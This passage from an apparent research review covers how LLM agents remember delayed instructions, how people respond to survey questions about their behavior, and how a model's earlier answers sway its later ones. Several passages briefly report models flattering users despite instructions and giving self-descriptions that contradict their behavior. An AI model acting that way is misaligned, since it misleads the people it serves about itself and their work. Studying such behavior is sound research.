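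In one form of support, which came close to a self-written if-then plan, the agent kept a running list of its pending intentions, the cue or time it expected for each, and whether it had finished them. This raised the average to 62.8% and cut false alarms across the eight models from 199 to 134. Six models improved, while GPT-5.3-Codex and Mistral Large did worse. Each model went through the same week only once with each form of support, so small differences may be noise. The benefit of the optional reminder is especially doubtful because most of it came from one small model, Qwen3-8B, which rose from 42% to 72%. The other seven gained an average of 1.5 points.

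When the software prompted agents more often, every 30 simulated minutes, to consider checking for cues, they completed more of the tasks with hidden cues, but false alarms rose to 489 and the average score fell to 57.8%. Even then, they completed only 16% of the tasks whose cue was hidden somewhere other than the clock. For example, an agent told to book an appointment when a slot appears in a portal can't follow the instruction if it never opens the portal.

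### Rules that fade and rules that persist

Delayed instructions can fail within a single response. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, gave three models a writing task with a formatting rule, then added questions or arithmetic problems to the same prompt. The models followed 86% to 89% of the rules without the extra work, and compliance fell by 1 to 20 percentage points with it. It fell most for rules that applied at the end of the response, such as closing with an exact phrase, in one case by 50 points. Compliance with bans on commas or particular words barely fell. Each kind of rule had only six examples, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

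Putting the rule under a prominent heading and adding a reminder at the end of the prompt brought compliance to 90–100%. The revised prompt also left out the original writing task, so the reminder may not be the only cause. Models were also worse at following several rules at once. Part of this is arithmetic, since a model that follows each of five rules 90% of the time, independently, will follow all five only 59% of the time. By contrast, people's competing plans about snacks seemed to interfere with one another.

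In long conversations, models followed prohibitions much less reliably than requirements. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) ran 4,416 trials in which models investigated a fault in a web application. Near the start, each model read a file with three requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report. Mistral Large 3 included the incident number in every report, but avoided bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25.

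The title overstates these results. Gamage recorded compliance rule by rule for only four of the twelve models. Three of them had trouble following prohibitions, while Gemma 4 followed almost every rule at every length. Most of the decline in compliance also came from the ban on bullet points, which models often use in reports of this kind. Mistral increasingly broke a ban on code blocks too, but compliance with the bans on headings, first-person pronouns and the word "however" stayed at 87% or above. Some requirements did not persist either. Qwen 3.5 reliably included the incident number but often omitted a phrase required at the end of each response.

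Gamage prefers the explanation that the policy file competes with more and more later text. A rival explanation is self-conditioning, in which the model continues patterns from its own earlier responses. Each response with an incident number gives the model another example to follow, but a response without bullet points shows no visible sign of the rule against them. Once the model breaks that rule, its bullet points also become examples. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Replacing the earlier responses with ones that follow all the rules, then letting the model continue, would help to separate them.

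The self-conditioning account would also explain why Gamage's results differ from Mittal's. The incident number appears in every response, so the model is repeating what it has just done. The closing phrase in Mittal's test has to appear once, after a lot of other text, with no earlier example to copy. Timing and repetition may therefore matter more than whether a rule requires or forbids something.

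### Storing the intention outside the model

Software can keep track of cues for an agent that tends to miss them. In *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, Zhao and Wu (2026) designed a store that records each intention as a trigger, an action and a status. An action is due when its status is pending and the available evidence satisfies its trigger.

Suppose on Monday a user asks an agent to book an appointment when a slot opens in a clinic's portal. On Tuesday she says she would prefer a video appointment. A slot appears on Wednesday.

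| Step | Event | Trigger | Action | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Monday's request | A slot is open in the portal | Book an appointment | Pending |
| Revise | Tuesday's change of mind | A slot is open in the portal | Book a video appointment | Pending |
| Filter | Wednesday, before the agent checks the portal | A slot is open in the portal | Book a video appointment | Pending |
| Decide | Wednesday, after the portal shows a slot | A slot is open in the portal | Book a video appointment | Done |

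The model handles the steps that require understanding language, such as extracting the intention from Monday's message and recognizing that Tuesday's message changes it. Ordinary code updates the record. Before each decision, the code also filters out intentions that are completed, canceled or not yet due. It keeps the clinic record because the agent must check the portal to find out whether there is a slot. The model then receives a short list of the remaining intentions, requests a look at the portal and judges whether the trigger has occurred. After the booking, the code marks the record as done so that the same slot does not lead to a second appointment.

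Zhao and Wu tested the store on PM-Bench against six ordinary memory systems, which save notes about the past and retrieve those that seem relevant. The figures are F1 scores.

| Model | No memory system | Ordinary memory systems | Intention store |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 67.7% | 46.5–58.3% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 57.4% | 43.9–54.4% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.8% | 40.6–52.5% | 57.2% |
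| Gemma-E2B | 4.2% | 0.0–6.6% | 66.2% |

Ordinary memory can do harm here because a note about a canceled appointment is just as similar to the current conversation as a note about one that is still on. The intention store was particularly good at tasks that carried over from one day to the next. DeepSeek-Chat missed 57% of those tasks without the store and none with it, although there were only seven. Getting through the week took 16 minutes with the store and just over one minute without it.

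Zhao and Wu conclude that small models with the store beat the best published result for large ones. However, their comparison was with the 65.1% average from PM-Bench, and GPT-5.4 alone had already reached 79.1%. The store also handles postponing, replacing and canceling, the same three kinds of revision that PM-Bench contains, so it may do less well when people change their minds in messier ways.

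Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) obtained similar results with a different design in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*. They tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, on PM-Bench. The models scored between 70% and 76% with the team's intention store, while GPT-4o scored 48% without memory. In one case, the user canceled a call to an insurance desk. The intention store dropped the task, but an ordinary memory system later proposed the call anyway. Ordinary memory did not always hurt performance, however. Simple retrieval raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 52% to 66%.

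Bei and colleagues also tested their system with parts removed. Deleting all pending intentions at each new event lowered the two Claude models' scores by only about two points, perhaps because the models could still read the earlier events in the context window. Breaking the links between each intention and the messages that had given rise to it lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score by over eight points. Checking an intention against its original wording may therefore be as useful as storing it. The two Claude models had help from the benchmark's scorer, which gave them feedback after each simulated day, but GPT-4o improved on PM-Bench without any feedback.

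### Results on newer models

By late 2026, newer models had overtaken those used in most of these experiments, and there appear to be no published TriggerBench or PM-Bench scores for the latest models. The best recent evidence comes from a harder test, *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which six systems looked after simulated household and work matters for 60 days. GPT-6 Astra resolved 61.6% of the issues in time, DeepSeek V4 Pro 48.3%, Claude Fable 5.1 36.1% and Grok 4.6 23.6%. Astra ran in different software from the others, which may have affected its score.

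The agents had to discover the issues for themselves, so the scores are weak evidence of how well they would follow an explicit instruction. Still, in about half of the failures, the agent had obtained all the main facts before the deadline. Newer models evidently still fail at times to act on information they have, at least on tasks this open-ended.

OptionWorld agents could also save notes and register conditions to watch for, so they sometimes wrote their own if-then plans. In one case, after its request for a rent review was rejected, Qwen3.8 Max saved a note to retry once a companion record arrived. Five days later it was still waiting as planned, but the condition was wrong. The rejection had never mentioned a companion record.

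Zhang and colleagues also tried reminders on two stalled tasks. A general prompt to review unfinished work led to no adequate action in six attempts. A prompt that mentioned following up, retrying and finding another approach led to adequate action in two of six attempts, only one of which resolved the issue in time. There were too few attempts to establish which reminder is better.

### How far the resemblance to people goes

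The meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues found that people benefit from if-then wording as well as from specific details. The closest test in agents, *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026), suggests otherwise. In 86 programming tasks, the researchers added one rule to the project's instruction file, requiring a particular comment in every function the agent added or changed. They tried four wordings of the rule and counted how often the agent followed it throughout a session.

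| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct ("Add the comment...") | 78.0% | 71.6% |
| Direct, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% |
| Conditional ("If you add or modify...") | 64.2% | 35.6% |
| Prohibition ("Never add or modify... without...") | 70.7% | 17.3% |

Two open-weight models rarely followed the rule in any form, but one of them also did worse with the conditional version than with either direct one. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that a conditional rule is easier to overlook because the agent first has to judge whether the condition applies. But the direct version also covered only functions that the agent added or changed, so it required the same judgment. The word "if" may make a rule look less urgent. The team tested only one rule, with one sentence of each type, and the condition was met in nearly every session. An if-then instruction might do better when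 the cue is rare and comes long after the instruction.

There is more support for the idea that specific instructions help agents as they help people. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports that an agent guiding people through a reflection exercise adjusted the length of its replies and the amount of advice it gave when the instructions changed. Instructions about its manner had less effect. Even after a firm warning against being too agreeable, the agent offered praise in about half of its turns. However, these instructions differed in content as well as precision, and they specified the response, not the cue.

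The clearest difference from people is that a model gains no automatic response from an if-then instruction. Its weights stay fixed, so it has to connect the instruction with the cue afresh each time it produces an output. In the human experiments, people with an if-then plan kept their advantage when a second task became harder. An explicit request helped GPT-4.1 in a similar way, but a competing task still cut its success on the cello-type tests from 100% to 60%.

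Software can supply the missing link between cue and action, and for some cues it can do so more reliably than a person. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) points out that a program always checks a condition when it reaches it, whereas a model might not follow a condition written in a prompt. If a task is due at nine o'clock, a few lines of code can start the agent at nine. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes a system for agents that operate a computer, in which a separate model watches the screen and fixed rules interrupt the agent when, for example, an error message has probably appeared. The rules are exact, but they depend on the watching model to recognize the error.

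An agent may also set its own triggers and leave software to monitor them, but the software can't ensure that the agent understands what the user now wants. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *Long-term Task-oriented Agent* with tasks such as finding a house or a car. The agent recorded what the user wanted, and a background program later sent it market updates. Claude Sonnet 4 handled 98% of the simple cases correctly, but only 72% of those in which the user's wishes changed after the first suitable offer. A version of Qwen3-32B that the researchers trained for these tasks handled 85% of the harder cases correctly.

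No published study appears to have compared agents that write their own if-then plans with agents that only state a goal. Research that combines implementation intentions with language models has mostly used the models to help people plan. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026), for instance, a chatbot explains the if-then format and asks the user to write a plan. The running list in PM-Bench comes closest to such a test, but Liu and Gabriel compared it with having no list, so the benefit could come from writing down the tasks, the cues or both. Researchers, rather than agents, wrote the coding rules, and all the agents that Shi and colleagues tested set triggers, so there were none without triggers for comparison.

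A direct comparison would be easy to run. Every agent would receive the same goal. Half would also write an if-then plan, and the rest would write a similar amount about the goal without naming a cue. The comparison would need to count false alarms as well as missed cues, because GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 behaved so differently. Presenting the same plans as a user's instructions would then show whether it matters that the agent wrote them.

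## Asking people what they will do

Since 1980, psychologists have reported that survey questions such as "Do you expect to vote tomorrow?" can change what people do, which is called the question-behavior effect. Researchers usually ask such questions only to record the answers, and people can answer them without deciding anything, whereas making an if-then plan involves deciding on an action and a cue. If the effect is real, some of the apparent benefit of goals, plans and promises could come from being asked to state them.

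### The first experiments

In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman published the first demonstration that asking people to predict their behavior can change it. Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues (1987) describe one of his experiments in *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote*. Of the people asked to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society, 49% said they would. When they later received a real request, 31% agreed, compared with 4% of people who had made no prediction. Sherman called such prediction errors "self-erasing." The predicted rate was 45 percentage points above the actual rate among people who had made no prediction, but only 18 points above the rate among those who had. Making a prediction could also discourage socially undesirable behavior. Wilding, Conner and colleagues (2016) report in *The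 question-behaviour effect* that 40% of people who had predicted their behavior went ahead with a socially undesirable act, compared with 68% of those who had not.

Greenwald's team tried the technique on the 1984 American presidential election. The evening before the vote, they telephoned 60 Ohio State University students who had registered to vote on campus. The callers asked every student whether they knew where and when to vote, and told those who did not. They also asked 32 of the students, chosen at random, whether they expected to vote. All 32 said yes, and the callers then asked for their main reason. Excluding four students who said they had voted elsewhere, 86.7% of the students asked for a prediction voted, compared with 61.5% of the others.

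A simple reminder cannot explain the gap, because both groups had just talked about the polling place. But the students who made a prediction also gave a reason, so we cannot tell whether the prediction or the reason mattered. The result was statistically significant by the usual test, but not after a standard correction for small samples. A parallel experiment with 62 students who had not yet registered to vote found a difference of about 10 points, which could easily have been due to chance.

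In *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior?*, Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein (1993) studied expensive purchases in a nationally representative sample of more than 40,000 people. Asking people whether they intended to buy a car raised purchases over the next six months by more than 35%. This is a relative increase, so the absolute change may have been small. If 2% of people would have bought a car anyway, a 35% rise would bring the figure to 2.7%, equivalent to a d of about 0.13. By the same conversion, the voting result is equivalent to 0.82 and Sherman's charity result to more than 1.2.

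### Why the reviews disagree

Later meta-analyses found much smaller effects on average than these early experiments on voting and charity work. *The question-behavior effect* (Rodrigues, O'Brien and French, 2015) pooled randomized trials on health, and *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) updated it. Three others also covered behavior such as shopping, voting and giving to charity: Wilding and colleagues' review, *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015), and *A Meta-Analytic Synthesis of the Question-Behavior Effect* (Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues, 2016).

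| Review | What it pooled | Average effect (d or g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodrigues and colleagues | 33 randomized trials on health | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.13 |
| Wood and colleagues | 116 published tests of intention or prediction questions | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 |
| Spangenberg and colleagues | 104 published and unpublished studies | 0.28 | 0.24 to 0.32 |
| Wilding and colleagues | 94 tests of questions of any kind | 0.14 | 0.11 to 0.18 |
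| Miles and colleagues | 43 randomized trials on health | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.09 |

Much of the disagreement comes from which studies each team included. Wood and colleagues included studies that were not randomized, in which the people who answered the questions might already have differed from the others. Wilding and colleagues also included such studies but reported them separately. The average effect was 0.20 in those studies and 0.07 in randomized controlled trials. They also rated each study on six possible sources of bias, including whether participants knew which group they were in and whether the researchers had reported all their outcomes. The average effect was 0.07 in the 27 tests with a low risk of bias on all six, and 0.20 in the other 67.

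The effect also varied with the type of question. In Wood and colleagues' review, questions that asked for a prediction had an average effect of 0.29, while questions about intentions had an effect of 0.12, which was not reliably different from zero. It is not clear that predicting works better than stating an intention, because all the studies of intention questions took place outside the laboratory and most measured behavior long after the question, which could also explain the smaller effect. Wilding and colleagues also included questions about past behavior, which averaged only 0.07 and lowered their overall figure.

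Effects are generally weaker under those conditions. Wood and colleagues found an average effect of 0.38 in laboratory studies and 0.17 in the field. But 91% of the laboratory studies measured behavior immediately after the question, compared with 4% of the field studies, so the delay could explain the difference as easily as the setting. People in a laboratory may also feel that the experimenter expects them to do what they have just said they would do.

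Two of the reviews disagree even on health behavior alone, where Wood and colleagues found 0.29 and Rodrigues and colleagues found 0.09. In their commentary *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) pointed out that the two teams had defined health behavior differently. For example, one review counted blood donation as health behavior, while the other counted it as helping people. When they re-sorted their own trials to match Wood's categories, their average for health rose to 0.14. The difference in definitions therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the gap.

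A study's result can also depend heavily on whom the researchers count. Suppose a clinic mails a questionnaire about screening to half its patients, and a third of them return it. Those who reply are probably keener on screening already, so comparing only them with the other half makes the questionnaire look more effective than it is. Comparing everyone who was due to receive the questionnaire with everyone who was not avoids this problem. Wilding and colleagues found seven studies that reported both analyses. The average effect was 0.42 when the researchers counted only people who had completed the questions, and 0.08 when they counted everyone.

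Every review that tested for publication bias found signs of it. Researchers often add such a comparison to a larger trial, and may not report it if it shows no effect. The trim-and-fill correction lowered Wood and colleagues' estimate from 0.24 to 0.15 and Wilding and colleagues' from 0.14 to 0.08. These corrected estimates may still be too high, because trim-and-fill hardly changed the average effect for if-then plans, but a stricter method cut it by more than half.

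### Larger and preregistered tests

In *Self-prophecy effects and voter turnout*, Gerber, Orlich and Smith (2003) later repeated the voting experiment with a larger and more typical group of voters, and found no evidence that predictions raised turnout. According to *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States*, a summary by the research center J-PAL, interviewers telephoned registered voters in a New England town of about 50,000 people in the two days before a presidential primary in March 2000. As in the original experiment, they first asked whether each person knew where and when to vote. They then drew a card to decide what to ask next. Some voters predicted whether they would vote, some gave the most important reason for voting, and some did both. A fourth group answered only two demographic questions.

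This design separated the prediction from the reason, which Greenwald's team had combined. Neither significantly affected turnout, alone or together. The researchers also used voting records from five earlier elections to check whether predictions worked only on occasional voters, since people who always or never vote have little room to change. They found no sign of this.

Greenwald's team had faced the same problem in the first of two Seattle experiments described in *The Self-Prophecy Effect* (Greenwald, Klinger and colleagues, 1988). About 86% of people who made a prediction voted, but so did 87% of those who made no prediction, which left almost no room for improvement. Across eight tests of voting, Wilding and colleagues found an average effect of 0.06, which was not reliably different from zero. If half of a group would have voted anyway, an effect of that size would raise turnout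 by between two and three percentage points.

Preregistered trials cast more general doubt on whether asking people about a behavior changes it. Among the health trials that Miles and colleagues reviewed, the average effect was −0.02 in the six with a preregistered protocol (59,053 participants in total) and 0.09 in the other 37. In the largest of the six, 39,538 British adults aged 50 to 74 received a letter about bowel cancer screening, and about half also received a questionnaire on their views and intentions. The questionnaire did not increase screening over the next six months. In another of the trials, with 4,638 people, questions about organ donation did not increase donor registration.

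Miles and colleagues still concluded that the effect is probably genuine, though small and inconsistent. In their review, trials with a lower risk of bias had an average effect of 0.07, slightly more than the rest, so poor methods alone did not seem to explain the effect. Two vaccination trials, with about 8,000 people in total, also averaged 0.07. But the reviewers accepted that publication bias might explain the overall result.

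The preregistered trials are a poor test of what Sherman and Greenwald reported. Three were about drinking or sexual behavior, where questions seem to have little effect anyway. The screening and organ donation trials included questions about how much people would regret not acting, and in Wood and colleagues' review, studies with such questions had an average effect of only 0.08. None of the five newest preregistered trials simply asked people to predict what they would do. The 2003 voting study did, and found no effect. The strongest evidence that asking for predictions changes behavior therefore still comes from mostly small studies that were not preregistered and often used students as participants.

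### Four explanations

Psychologists have proposed four main explanations, and each implies that the effect should be stronger under certain conditions. No study in Wood and colleagues' review had measured all these conditions, so the team had raters score the 116 tests on some conditions and worked out others from the published reports. They then checked whether tests with higher scores had found larger effects.

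According to the attitude accessibility account, a question about voting brings to mind how a person feels about voting, and people are more likely to act on an attitude that comes to mind easily. Questions should therefore encourage people who like the behavior and discourage those who dislike it. Morwitz and Fitzsimons (2004) found some direct evidence for this. After answering questions about purchase intentions, people were more likely to choose brands they liked and less likely to choose brands they disliked. However, two other teams found that making a prediction did not make attitudes easier to recall. The account also does not easily explain an experiment by Godin and colleagues, in which a questionnaire still had a small effect on blood donation a year later, long after the attitude would have stopped coming to mind easily.

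For each study, Wood and colleagues combined a rating of people's likely attitude with the share who answered the questions, to estimate how many had a favorable attitude brought to mind. Studies with higher estimates tended to show larger effects, but the estimates explained less than 0.1% of the variation between studies, and the association disappeared once the team controlled for other features. Asking more questions should also have made attitudes easier to recall, but it did not increase the effect.

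Cognitive dissonance offers a different explanation. Predicting that you will vote reminds you both that you ought to vote and that you have sometimes failed to, and the contrast is uncomfortable. UC Irvine's *Will you cast a presidential ballot on Nov. 8?* (2016), a press release about Spangenberg and colleagues' review, describes two ways to relieve the discomfort, which are to vote or to persuade yourself that voting isn't very important. If this explanation is right, effects should be largest where failing to act would feel worst. Wood and colleagues found no such pattern. Few people feel guilty about not buying something like a candy bar, yet questions had a larger effect on shopping (0.34) than on helping others (0.19).

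Wilding and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier review, were more favorable to dissonance. They reanalyzed the same data with another statistical procedure, and this time the expected level of discomfort predicted the size of the effect, but in the opposite direction to what dissonance implies. They found a pattern they could interpret as support only among studies with the highest possible discomfort rating, where effects were larger on more difficult behaviors. Researchers who look for such combinations after a simpler test has failed are likely to find some by chance.

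They also reported a new trial in which people received a questionnaire about bowel screening, some with an offer of £5 for returning it. They reasoned that people who are paid to answer can attribute their answers to the money, and so feel less discomfort. The results fit this reasoning, since 97.8% of the unpaid group returned a screening kit, compared with 94.3% of the paid group and 94.5% of people who had received an unrelated questionnaire. But across the studies in Wood and colleagues' review, effects were larger when participants were paid (0.36) than when they were not (0.19), the opposite of what this reasoning implies.

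The other two explanations concern how easily an action comes to mind. Sherman suggested that people who predict an action also imagine themselves doing it, and that the imagined action comes back to mind when the opportunity arises. Levav and Fitzsimons (2006) added that when an action is easy to picture, people take that ease as a sign that they will probably do it. In their experiments, questions had larger effects when the wording matched what people already wanted. An example is asking people who dislike the idea of eating fatty food whether they will *avoid* it, which is presumably easier for them to picture than eating it. Across the 116 tests, however, a closer match between wording and attitude was associated with slightly smaller effects.

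According to the processing fluency account of Janiszewski and Chandon (2007), someone who has already considered whether to buy a particular product will find the same decision easier the next time, and may mistake that ease for a wish to buy. If so, a question should affect a later choice only when the two match closely. In their experiments, general questions about shopping affected general purchase ratings but not specific ones, and specific questions affected specific ratings but not general ones. Wood and colleagues scored how well each question matched the behavior in action, target, context and timing, and found no relation between these scores and the size of the effect.

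These results are only weak evidence against each explanation. The raters had to guess how participants in other people's experiments would have felt, and no published study had measured participants' discomfort and tested whether it produced the effect. Different mechanisms might also operate in different studies and cancel out in the average. Spangenberg and colleagues, using an overlapping set of studies, reported varying degrees of support for explanations based on attitudes, consistency, fluency and motivation. Alternatively, much of the variation between studies may come from their methods and from selective publication, in which case no psychological explanation would account for much of it.

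A mailed questionnaire may also work just by reminding people. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta argued that the most useful comparison for public health would be between a questionnaire and an ordinary prompt, because many trials had compared a questionnaire with no contact. The dissonance explanation would require a language model to feel discomfort, and the fluency explanation would require it to feel ease, but an earlier answer could make related information easier to use without the model feeling anything.

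### When asking backfires

A question intended to encourage a behavior can make people who dislike the behavior less likely to do it. Conner and colleagues (2011) found that questions reduced attendance at health checks among people with negative attitudes. This fits the attitude accessibility account. It also means that an average effect near zero may combine increases among some people with decreases among others.

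Questions may also provoke resistance. Godin and colleagues suggested that people see questions about regret as an attempt to manipulate them, which would explain why studies that include such questions find weaker effects. Researchers have also weakened the question-behavior effect by teaching people that a question about their intentions can be a form of persuasion. *Theory Content, Question-Behavior Effects, or Form of Delivery Effects* (2019) considers whether the length of a questionnaire, rather than its content, had made people less willing to become organ donors in an earlier trial. The longer questionnaire also contained different questions, so the trial cannot separate the effect of length from that of content.

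The most serious concern is that questions about harmful behavior might encourage it. Williams, Block and Fitzsimons (2006) found that asking students about their intentions to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14% to 26%. In the same paper, asking about illegal drug use increased reported use. The question may bring drug use to mind and so make it more appealing to people who privately enjoy it but know that others condemn it. Or the first questionnaire may have made students more willing to admit to drug use in the second. After this result, some researchers recommended that surveys avoid asking about risky behavior.

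Other studies found the opposite. Levav and Fitzsimons found that questions reduced how much fatty food people ate, and *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues, 2018) cites a study in which people were drinking 18% less one year after answering questions about their drinking. Across 18 tests of risky or undesirable behavior, Wood and colleagues found an average effect of −0.05, with a plausible range from −0.23 to 0.13. The results varied far more than chance would explain, so this average does not rule out harm in particular cases.

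Wilding and colleagues' review suggests that widespread harm is unlikely. In studies with a low risk of bias, the average effect was −0.03 for unhealthy behaviors, if anything a slight decrease, and 0.10 for healthy ones. A well-conducted survey about drinking will probably not change how much most people drink. The review included only two tests on illegal drugs, which is too few to draw the same conclusion about them.

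## How a model's own earlier answers change its later ones

Merely asking people about a behavior seems to change it only slightly. An earlier answer can change a language model's later ones a good deal, but it does not always make them more consistent with it, and it does not always matter whether the model gave the earlier answer itself.

### A questionnaire before the task

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, 2026) ran the closest equivalent of the question-behavior experiments on language models. They gave 11 models a questionnaire about a specific behavior and a task that measured that behavior. The questionnaire followed the Theory of Planned Behavior, which predicts what people do from their attitudes, the social pressure they perceive, their sense of control and their intentions. For one item, models rated how strongly they agreed that they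 intended to flip cards carefully in a card game.

In the card game, the models chose how many cards to turn over, knowing that a card could bring a gain or a loss. In the test of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with other people's opinions, they answered a moral dilemma, read a conflicting opinion and answered again. In the honesty test, they answered factual questions, rated their confidence and later rated it again. The last task measured stereotyped associations. People show these without meaning to, so the researchers treated only the other three behaviors as voluntary.

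Each model did each task under 54 settings, which varied the randomness of its output, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the version of the questionnaire. The two versions described different policies, such as playing carefully or playing for large gains. The model received no instruction to act on its answers. In one condition the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, and in the other the task was in a new conversation with no record of the questionnaire.

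When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, a model's answers and behavior had an average correlation of 0.40 across the three voluntary tasks. Meta-analyses of people's intentions report similar or somewhat higher averages, but they compare different people, while these correlations compare one model with itself under different settings. The table gives the results for each task, using the part of the questionnaire that best predicted behavior. The last column shows how well a model's behavior in one condition predicted its behavior in the other.

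| Task | Answers and behavior, same conversation | Answers and behavior, separate conversations | Behavior across the two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

In a shared conversation, the correlation varied widely between models, from 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which tended to do the opposite of what its answers suggested. When the conversations were separate, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive correlation, and Qwen3-235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. A standard personality questionnaire, with general items such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious," predicted almost nothing in either condition.

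Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model's answers about itself might match its behavior. The first is a shared cause. If training has made a model cautious, it may both describe itself as cautious and play cautiously, and its answers will predict its behavior even in a separate conversation. The second is priming by visible text. A questionnaire about careful play leaves sentences about careful play in the context window, and these make careful play more likely until a new conversation removes them.

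By this test, the match on sycophancy came from the visible text. The models gave similar questionnaire answers in both conditions (a correlation of 0.59), but their behavior in one condition did not predict their behavior in the other. For Qwen3-235B, behavior in the two conditions had an almost perfect inverse correlation (−0.96), so the model was most sycophantic with the questionnaire in view under the same settings in which it was least sycophantic without it. The questionnaire evidently changed the model's behavior, although a correlation doesn't measure by how much.

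Stereotyped associations gave the clearest sign of a shared cause, because the models behaved almost identically with and without the questionnaire. But the correlation was negative, so the more strongly a model stated that it intended to judge without bias, the more stereotyped its responses were. The honesty result is less certain because one version of that questionnaire described well-calibrated confidence and the other described stable confidence, which are not opposites. The researchers call their interpretation provisional for this reason. Training alone cannot be the shared cause, because a model's weights were the same in every setting. Something that varied, such as the system prompt, must have influenced both its answers and its behavior.

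The design also does not show whether the models were influenced by their own answers at all. Starting a new conversation removed both the questions and the answers, so in the shared conversation a model may simply have followed the policy the researchers had described. Kocielnik and colleagues observed that models asked to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it.

### From one answer to the next

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) kept the questions the same to isolate the effect of the answer. The experiment tested 22 open-weight models, with 0.5 to 73 billion weights, on 120 subjects, including games, foods, animals and social groups. Armstrong asked six yes-or-no questions about each subject, in pairs. For chess, one pair asks whether it is a sport and then whether it is mainly a hobby.

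The system prompt told the model to answer like a randomly chosen adult taking an opinion survey. Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to the first question instead of letting it generate one. The two versions of the conversation differed only in that word, so any difference in the second answer must come from it.

Armstrong measured the difference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "Yes" divided by the probability of "No," and called it the coupling:

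coupling = log-odds of a second "Yes" after a first "Yes" − log-odds of a second "Yes" after a first "No"

Suppose the log-odds of the model answering "Yes" to the second question are 1.0 after it answers "Yes" to the first and −0.5 after it answers "No." The coupling is the difference, 1.0 − (−0.5) = 1.5. The model then answers "Yes" to the second question about 73% of the time after a "Yes" and 38% after a "No."

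A positive coupling means that the first answer makes the same word more likely as the second answer, and a negative coupling means that it makes the opposite word more likely. Which sign is consistent depends on how the two questions are related. Someone who has just called chess a sport should be less willing to call it mainly a hobby, so consistent answers to that pair would show a negative coupling.

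In 21 of the models, changing the first answer moved the probability of a second "Yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points, and the share of pairs with positive coupling ranged from 12% to 93%. In the remaining model, the very small Qwen3-0.6B, the average was 71 points and the coupling was positive for nearly every pair, so the model was mostly repeating its first answer.

Armstrong then traced the effect inside the models. A model represents each position in the text as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. For each question, Armstrong subtracted the list for an inserted "No" from the list for an inserted "Yes", which gives a direction from "No" to "Yes". The more closely two questions' directions lined up, the more positive their coupling tended to be. This correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 on subjects that Armstrong had not used to choose the layer.

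Armstrong then averaged the arrows from all topics into one shared direction. To cancel it, Armstrong replaced each list's component along that direction with its average value in ordinary text, across a band of layers, and left the rest of the list unchanged. This left at most 17% of the coupling in any model, while canceling a random direction left at least 75%.

The same direction worked for games, foods, animals and people, so the first answer seems to leave a general yes-or-no signal rather than a detailed belief about chess. The direction must also carry part of a model's general tendency to say yes or no, because canceling it changed some answers to single questions with nothing before them. Even with a gentler version of the procedure, 40% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers to these questions changed, although most models kept at least 90% of theirs.

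The same signal had different effects in different models. Attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier positions to later ones. In the smallest model, ten heads accounted for all of the coupling, while in the two largest, the top ten accounted for only 28% and 40%.

Training could reverse the effect. Armstrong compared three base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions trained to follow instructions. Pushing a base model's internal state toward "Yes" moved the second answer toward "No" on 0% to 21% of questions. The same push moved it toward "No" on 14% to 49% of questions in the instruction-trained versions, and on 96% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release built on one of the same base models.

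In that last model, even changing the system prompt could reverse the effect. The coupling was positive for 12% of pairs when the prompt asked for survey answers, and for 81% when it described a helpful assistant. An agent's earlier answers could therefore push its later ones in opposite directions, depending on an instruction unrelated to either.

A large coupling can also leave the final answer unchanged when the model is already nearly certain of it. Log-odds of 5 and 8 differ by 3, twice the coupling in the example above, but they correspond to probabilities of 99.3% and 99.97%. In about two thirds of the pairs Armstrong tested on instruction-trained models, the model gave its answer to the second question a probability of at least 99% when asked that question alone.

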